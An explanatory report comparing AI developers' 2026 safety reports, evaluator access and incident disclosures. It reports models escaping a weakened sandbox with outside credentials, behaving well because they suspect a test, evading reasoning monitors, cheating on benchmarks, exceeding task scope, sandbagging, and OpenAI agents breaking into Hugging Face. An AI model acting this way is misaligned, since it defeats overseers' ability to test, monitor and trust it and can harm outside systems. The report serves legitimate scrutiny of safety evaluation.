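| Capability threshold | The level at which the developer's policy demands more protection |
| Task and sample size | What the model had to do, how many times, and who graded it |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, reasoning effort and extra training |
| Human baseline | How well experts or novices do on the same task |
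| Safeguards | Whether filters and refusal training were on or off |
| Result | The score, the scoring rule and the margin of uncertainty |
| Deciding result | The score that would have led to a different decision |

Elicitation includes setting how much a model may reason before it answers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta released the model on 2 September but held back the highest reasoning setting until it had finished more safety tests. The setting also affects comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* points out that the Claude model ran at "xhigh" effort and the OpenAI model at "high", so part of the gap may come from the setting.

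Safeguards can change which model a test score describes. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser filters and is available only to vetted organisations. When Fable's filter blocks a request, an older model answers it, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biology score for Fable with its filters on would therefore be partly a score for Opus 5. It would be suitable for judging what the public can get out of the product, but not what the underlying model could do if stolen.

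A model's reported failure rate depends on how the test is scored. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes research that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, which criticises single-prompt tests. Anthropic prefers simulated conversations, and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. If a model gives inappropriate answers 2% of the time, independently each time, it will fail 2% of single-prompt tests and 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of conversations with twenty answers. Both figures are correct, but a company that reports the conversation figure will show a failure rate more than sixteen times as high as one that reports the single-prompt figure.

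Developers most often leave out the test result that would decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold. Without it, a company can find almost any score acceptable. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's latest flagship, partly addresses this omission. Its biology chapter has one group of tests for the High level, another for the Critical level, and a third headed "Additional informational assessments", so a reader can see which tests bear on which threshold.

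### Which reports to compare

Flagship models now last about two months, so any comparison needs a date.

| Developer | Flagship at the end of September 2026 | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, system card of 17 November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon, announced 28 October |
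| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Wonder, 12 October |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.8, still in training on 10 November |

The fullest report doesn't always cover the newest model. Google's long safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is about the older of its two models, while the company's newest cyber scores are for Carbon. Google first gave Carbon to a group of cyber defenders, then opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Meta launched Muse Wonder with a model card and promised a full report "soon", much as it had with Muse Spark in April.

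xAI is the hardest to place. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, dates that release to 21 September. (SpaceX bought xAI in February.) Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6, from August, the first Grok model with any extensive documentation. That is a little hard on xAI after its Grok 4 card of 2025, but it does show how recently the company began to write at length. The biology table below uses the Grok 4 figures. They illustrate a way of reporting and say little about xAI's current models.

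### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic has two thresholds in this area. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity now limits such work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the first threshold and below the second, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, explaining that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 before.

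Anthropic had people use Mythos 5.2 to work on one of two scientific problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth metals. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth problem, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

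Several of the eight questions have answers here. The threat is the design of new weapons, the threshold is CB-2, and the graders' estimate serves as a rough human baseline. Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 93%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the participants worked in teams and influenced one another. The figure also rests on opinions about what the participants could have done without the model. A comparison group working without it would measure the difference directly. On elicitation, the teams had significant trouble with the products and tools around the model, so a smoother set-up might have produced better work.

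Anthropic omits only the result that would have changed its conclusion, which readers need because the measurements are mixed. The time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic emphasized the low feasibility and what it called "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing superficially relevant research and overrating small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not explained how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change its mind. He also doubts that this method will identify a dangerous model in advance when one comes.

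| Model | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Exercise with 32 participants; feasibility never above 3 out of 10 | Below CB-2; deciding result not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Separate tests for the High and Critical levels | High |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests against critical capability levels, further question sets and outside testing | Various thresholds not ruled out, all risk areas taken together |
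| Muse Wonder | Model card; full report promised | High risk not ruled out without safeguards; moderate or lower with them |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 71% on a virology test; specialists 22.1% | High scores do not necessarily mean higher risk |

OpenAI's and Meta's conclusions in the last column measure different things. OpenAI's "High", as reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes what the model can do, while Meta's "moderate or lower" describes the risk that remains once its protections are working. The labels alone therefore don't show that Muse Wonder is safer. Meta could not rule out that the model's capabilities reached its own high-risk threshold, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

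OpenAI and Anthropic also use different names for similar biological risk thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined High in biology as meaningful help for a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat, which is very nearly Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI's Critical level, like CB-2, involves new threats. A finding of "High" in OpenAI's report therefore means roughly the same as "CB-1 but not CB-2" in Anthropic's.

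Google's layout follows the eight questions most closely. The Argon report's roughly eleven pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk have headings for threat modelling, the assessment against each kind of threshold, independent testing and a conclusion, and there is a separate part on elicitation. One heading covers deliberate underperformance, which belongs in a biology chapter because a model that underperformed on pathogen tests would appear harmless.

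A report with good headings can still contain results that are hard to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, often found scores in the report he had no way to interpret. In the shorter model card, Google wrote that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which does not help a reader who does not know the thresholds.

xAI did supply one thing that many tests lack, a human baseline on the same questions, and without it few readers would know whether the score is alarming. The baseline still doesn't make scores portable. xAI's figure covers only the text questions and the web version of Grok 4, so nobody should use it to rank the model against Muse Spark, for which Meta reported a score on the test of that name.

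### Cyber, and why the scores don't rank the models

| Model | Evidence | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | At or above Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card | No indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities | Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tests that inform the assessment of the Critical level | High for the released model, one level below Critical |
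| Gemini 4 Carbon | 88.2%, 54.8% and 71.0% on three outside tests | Better than its predecessors at finding, assessing and fixing flaws |
| Muse Wonder | Includes a benchmark of refusals to help with cyber misuse | Moderate or lower risk with safeguards |

These conclusions are about different things. OpenAI states a level under its safety framework, while Meta states a level of remaining risk. The statements about Mythos 5.2 and Carbon are claims about quality, like those in advertisements. Meta measured refusals, which show whether a model will help an attacker but not how much help it could give.

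Anthropic's and Google's scores look more comparable than the conclusions do. A buyer who wants a model for finding security flaws might compare Mythos 5.2's 89.6% with Carbon's 88.2% and choose Mythos. The table applies the eight questions to both scores. It uses the article on Mythos 5.2 and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). "Not reported" means that the article doesn't cover the point, though the company's own documents may.

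| Question | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and threshold | Not reported | Not reported |
| Test | CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's own | SEC-bench Pro, from outside Google |
| Task | Find flaws that others have already published | Find flaws in real-world software |
| Sample size | 1,829 | Not reported |
| Elicitation | Not reported | Not reported |
| Human baseline | Not reported | Not reported |
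| Safeguards | Looser than in Fable 5.2 | Off |
| Result | 89.6%, no margin reported | 88.2%, no margin reported |
| Deciding result | Not reported | Not reported |

Chance could produce a gap this small. If each of the 1,829 flaws counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the Mythos score is √(0.896 × 0.104 / 1,829), or 0.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, 1.4 points either way, which is as large as the gap between the two models. Carbon's score has its own margin of error, which makes the gap more uncertain still.

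A larger sample would not help, because the tasks differ, and the gap between two models can change with the task. On CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 beat its Opus 5.5 by 8.3 points, far more than chance would explain. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations.

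Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more of the known flaws in Anthropic's test than its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. At Mozilla, which used both models to search the code of the Firefox browser, an engineer said that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. The test's upper limit explains part of this gap. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, so Mythos 5.1 must have scored about 78%, and even a perfect score would have been only 28% higher than that. The test therefore could not have shown a doubling. Because the choice of task can change the measured improvement this much, a difference of 1.4 points between two different tasks is no evidence of which model is better.

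To rank the two, someone would have to run both on the same tasks, with the same tools and reasoning effort and with safeguards in the same state. Using the same benchmark does not guarantee these conditions. Google reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if a flaw is exploitable, and Anthropic used it for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also used difficult ExploitGym problems for Astra, but to test restraint, by checking whether the model would leave a planted bait alone.

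Some claims may be true, but outsiders cannot compare or check them because a model or tester is not named. Google's Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than "another lab's large frontier model". Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm's report that every other frontier model the firm had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

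### Deception, evaluation awareness and other misbehaviour

The companies have no common list of subjects to test for misaligned behaviour, let alone common tasks. Anthropic's clearest numbers are about sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. The company deliberately weakened one and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which a model could solve only by getting out.

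| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is good reporting because it includes the task, the sample and the earlier models. The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance. The last two rows are a tie, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points across 1,800 scenarios is only about four scenarios.

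But Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. A leaky sandbox with a task that cannot be completed inside it would likely make a capable model suspicious. The 3.1% could therefore mean that training made Mythos 5.2 more obedient or that the model became better at recognising a trap. Anthropic concedes that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it draws on other evidence, such as reviews of transcripts from its own staff's use. Reporting the escape rate separately for runs in which the model voiced suspicion would help, although a model can be suspicious without mentioning it.

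Anthropic's overall risk rating has not followed these test scores. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low" because of disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, even though its escape rate was about 85% below that of Mythos 5.1. Giving more weight to what models have done than to a staged test seems sensible, but it leaves readers unable to tell what test result would change the rating. xAI, by contrast, set a numerical limit on lying under pressure, but it released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of that limit.

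Google's models raise the same problem of test awareness. Mowshowitz found that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In one passage he quotes, Argon decides not to hijack a compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. A grader would record good behaviour, but that reason for it would not apply when the model did not expect researchers to be watching.

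Graders could see that reasoning because Argon writes it out before acting. The text is readable by default, but Argon can often misbehave without being caught by a monitor that reads it, though this somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more space to whether monitors can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning than to any other subject, covering it on pages 43 to 70. More than twenty pages on alignment come first, with tests of whether Astra deceives users about its coding or about a broken search tool, whether it obeys restrictions, and whether agents communicate with each other when they shouldn't. OpenAI also simulated its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how often Astra would misbehave in real work.

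Google gives two absolute figures for Carbon. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model tried to cheat in 0.4% of cases and never succeeded. Google reports the other results only as changes from an earlier state, as it did in its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alerts about serious unintended behaviour during coding work fell by almost 80%, and actions beyond the scope of the task fell by 26%.

Reported changes also depend on the baseline, and Mowshowitz accuses Google of choosing it to suit the result. He writes that the Argon report compares the model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anyone making a comparison can guard against this by choosing the baseline model beforehand and marking any score it lacks as missing.

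Meta assessed loss of control for Muse Wonder and rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta calls the model "our most aligned model to date", and OpenAI has called Astra its "most aligned model". Each company is using its own tests to compare the model with its own earlier ones, so both claims can be true, but they don't show which of the two models is better aligned.

### AI research automation

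The last subject is whether models can speed up the development of new models. This possibility worries safety researchers because faster progress leaves less time to test each system. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for what it calls AI self-improvement, but did not give GPT-6.2 Sol that rating. Anthropic declared no comparable threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI and Anthropic used different thresholds, so their findings do not show that Astra is the better researcher. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set High at the equivalent of giving every researcher in the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold in the Opus 5.5 card was a sustained doubling of the pace of development as a result of AI. A company could easily give all its researchers a good assistant without doubling its pace, because experiments would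 still have to wait for computing power and for people to decide what to try.

Anthropic's threshold is a number, which is useful because people can argue about whether it has been reached. Shortly before the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks that, given this estimate, Anthropic should not have confidently stated that the threshold had not been reached, and he considers this the one real error in the company's assessment.

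Anthropic can fairly reply that METR's estimate refers to a newer model that Anthropic uses internally, while Mythos 5.2 is a version of the previous one. But Mowshowitz himself says the two are reasonably close in ability, and a threshold for the speed of research inside a company should cover whatever models its researchers are using.

The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures "do not show" a sustained twofold acceleration. An estimate of 1.9 is consistent with that statement, but the true figure could still be above 2, and a range that extends to 3 makes that quite likely. Anthropic's wording treats a company as below the threshold until someone shows that it is above. If the threshold is meant to trigger precautions in time, a company with these numbers should have to show that it is below.

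### What page counts track

Because results are hard to compare, people compare the reports' lengths instead. Figures that circulated in July 2026 gave 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, about 160 for Meta, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long commentary on the Claude card, also gives 319 pages. Meta's figure fits its Muse Spark report, which has more than 150 pages. The figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 are plausible but less certain, and a single figure for Google can be very misleading.

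| Document | Pages |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | More than 200 |
| Muse Spark safety report | More than 150 |
| Gemini 4 Argon model card | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety and security report | 217 |

Google and Anthropic disclose about the same amount when Google's separate safety report is included. Comparing only Google's model card with Anthropic's system card makes Anthropic seem to disclose about fifteen times as much. Anthropic also splits its material, putting its reasoning about misalignment in an August 2026 risk report that its later cards refer to. The drop from 319 pages to a little over 200 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company became less open.

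Developers that cover more subjects write longer reports. Anthropic's cards, for example, include an assessment of the model's own welfare, which adds pages but no information about biological weapons. Repetition also makes cards longer without making them more informative. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section of the Mythos 5.2 card, and he skips much of OpenAI's text because it looks exactly as he would expect. Companies have reason to keep such passages, since new readers need them and leaving them out would cause suspicion.

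Very short reports tend to leave things out. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card "stingy" and complains that it tells readers relatively little about what is going on. But Mowshowitz was also frustrated by Google's 217 pages, which gave scores without making clear what they meant. Anthropic needed only one figure, 1,829, to let readers calculate the margin of error in its cyber test.

Where a safety report puts its findings can matter more than how long it is. The GPT-6 Astra card doesn't begin its assessment of dangerous capabilities until page 71. The earlier pages cover topics such as jailbreaks, health advice and monitoring, and mention biology and cyberattacks only in the opening overview. In the GPT-6.2 card, published eleven weeks later, OpenAI moved the assessment to the second chapter.

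## Outside evaluation and incident disclosure

Developers write their own safety reports, so a reader who doubts a result needs someone else to have tested the model. External evaluators, people or organizations outside the developer, can do this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, expects them to confirm safety claims and contribute independent methods and expertise. It describes how to use them "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when to involve them.

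### What an evaluator needs

To measure a model's abilities apart from its safeguards, an evaluator needs access to a version with the filters off or, better, a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

Giving testers only a short time with a model tends to make it look weaker than it is, because a model that fails a task in the first few days may succeed once testers find better prompts or tools. Information about safeguards also matters, because testers who know how a monitoring system works can look for its gaps, as a well-informed attacker would, instead of guessing.

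An evaluator can be paid and still be independent if its fee doesn't depend on its findings, but the hope of another contract can still influence it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. They also warn about evaluators who hold shares in a developer or later take a job there.

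Finally, an evaluator needs the right to publish its findings. If a company commissions five tests and releases only the two most flattering results, readers will get the wrong impression even if both are accurate.

### What the developers told the Future of Life Institute

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how outsiders had tested their most capable public model before release. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the survey. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no such testing. The other four said they had, though Anthropic left most of the follow-up questions blank.

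| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model? | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and others | UK AI Security Institute; refers to its system cards for more |
| What ties do testers have? | Varies; gives testers free use of its models as needed | Pays testers, whatever they conclude | No answer | No answer |
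| What was the fullest access? | Helpful-only model | Model with filters off | Helpful-only model | No answer |
| Was there a limit on queries? | Yes, above the public limit | Yes, above the public limit | Yes, above the public limit | No answer |
| Does the company keep testers' prompts and results? | Not if testers ask and it is feasible | No | No answer | No answer |

OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two companies answered the question about time, and both chose "more than two weeks", so neither gave any tester three weeks or more without a break.

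The survey defined an independent tester as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI said it had used such testers, but it listed only METR and the two government institutes as free of financial ties and of material commercial dependency. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio appear only on its list of testers without governance ties. So some of the testing that OpenAI counted would not meet the survey's definition. This is understandable, because small organisations need income. It would be more serious if their pay depended on the result. Google says that pay doesn't, but outsiders would have to see the contracts to check.

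OpenAI gave the most detail about safeguards. It showed the UK AI Security Institute early versions of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' written reasoning. Google switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject, so a cyber specialist may still have run into filters for other subjects.

The pool of testers is small. Apollo Research worked for three of the four companies, and METR turned down a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5 partly because it lacked the capacity.

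An outside test can also come too late or cover a slightly different model. One respondent said outsiders had finished testing only after staff across the company were using the model, while another said they had finished before then. Google made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and did not mention them in the model card.

Because of the blanks in Anthropic's entries, readers can't use this survey to rank it against OpenAI or Google on the access or time it gave testers. The blanks don't show that Anthropic gave testers worse terms, and in October 2026 it explained its arrangements with evaluators at length.

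### Who controls the evaluator's report

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish freely about tests they run on a released model but need the company's approval to publish findings from before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, although it checks summaries with the evaluator for accuracy. Google listed only one arrangement, in which it writes a summary itself and has the final say over it. According to an answer that is probably Anthropic's, evaluators may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

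These terms became a public dispute in the autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' October article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

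Both companies objected to this description. Anthropic said evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

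The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms their most important claim, the right to approve, for new evaluators. This right gives the company a veto, whereas a right to comment would only let it correct mistakes. New evaluators are in the weakest position to resist, and Anthropic did not tell Reuters when an evaluator stops counting as new.

The companies have proprietary information to protect, and they worry that evaluators could carry it to a rival. Measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some of the information could help malicious actors. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as vital intellectual property can be what readers need to judge a risk.

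ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish about METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. He wrote that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, but that "we redacted a lot", which makes the work harder for others to check. In his view, explaining what drives the acceleration would have given away commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. If he is right about the second point, publishing the evidence could have increased the danger METR was measuring, but readers still have to take the estimate largely on METR's word.

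### The report on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI let two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Reuters, the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

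OpenAI removed nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

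That admission matters more than the redactions. Even if OpenAI had asked for nothing improper, the evaluators knew that a harsh report might prevent future reports of this kind. In the survey earlier that year, OpenAI had quoted METR as saying that it made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone" in a previous review. This time the evaluators did change the tone, which can affect how seriously readers take an unchanged finding.

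A separate pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed on the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. Those terms are stricter than the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters the same month. OpenAI may have changed its practice between the pilot and that statement, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

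### The evaluators' conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, had already set out the evaluators' own terms in an open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it by the time of the Reuters report.

The letter accepts that companies may redact text to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It calls for a time limit on the redaction process and full editorial control for the evaluator. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports does not meet this condition, while OpenAI's removal of confidential material could meet it, depending on how widely OpenAI defines "confidential".

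Other conditions in the letter address pressure on evaluators that no redaction rule can prevent. Evaluators should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, keep their funding after an unflattering report, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to settle a question.

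### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to its staff's, often for longer than a single test requires. Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The letter also cites statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

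Anthropic first named Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories defined in advance. It plans three tiers of evaluators with different access, and some evaluators will need its permission to publish.

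OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
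| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These are valuable subjects, and outsiders rarely get to study a model during training. But OpenAI offered only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He is right about the wording of the offer. An evaluator given access for one project can answer its original question, but it may need permission to investigate something unexpected. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to what Altman pledged.

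Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an evaluator with full access to files can still miss a problem that employees are afraid to mention. The letter calls for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but its clause on retaliation covers only the evaluators.

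### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which put some pressure on companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI to act. The voluntary, one-page accord includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but does not specify how the reviews should work.

A timetable followed on 3 December (CNA, 2026), after officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

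| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

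Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor by the first deadline. The reported milestones don't cover who can serve as an auditor, what the auditor may see or whether it will publish anything. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have only a month before its board committee is due to meet, which is hardly enough time for a thorough assessment. The first meeting will probably review plans more than results.

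Government institutes are an alternative to auditors that companies choose and pay, but they are not necessarily more open. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government testers prefer not to publish their full findings. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported in August that the Trump administration had also kept its framework for voluntary government reviews private. Politics can also interrupt the institutes' access to models. Until 11 October, the administration blocked American developers from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

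### Doubts about the evaluators themselves

Even an evaluator with perfect terms may be too close to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the staff and funding of the forum's members. He found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that people move between all three. He applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggested that most people would trust inspections of oil companies materially less if the companies' investors had funded the inspectors.

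Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, in a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. METR and Redwood's remarks about the Hugging Face report support that point.

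Bak-Coleman regards claims that AI could destroy humanity as cranky, so he has little sympathy for organisations that grew out of that concern. His evidence shows connections but no altered findings. People able to test a frontier model tend to have worked at a company that builds one, so a rule excluding all former employees would leave very few evaluators. Waiting periods between jobs and full disclosure of donors' holdings would have much smaller drawbacks. Funding from sources other than the industry's investors would help more but is harder to find.

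### How developers disclose incidents

An incident can reveal a problem that evaluators missed before release because nobody had thought to test for it, but the public learns of it only if the developer or a victim reports it. The table compares three disclosures from 2026.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | What was in the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 29 July | A first account, then detailed reports on 26 August |
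| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | 30 July | The models involved and the number of organisations |
| OpenAI: six further incidents | During the previous six months | Mid-September | The kinds of misbehaviour |

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack was the fastest and eventually the most detailed. Fortune (2026) reported the disclosure on 29 July, at most 16 days after the attack ended. But Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, according to its technical report. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, so its speed is weak evidence of how it handles incidents that only it knows about.

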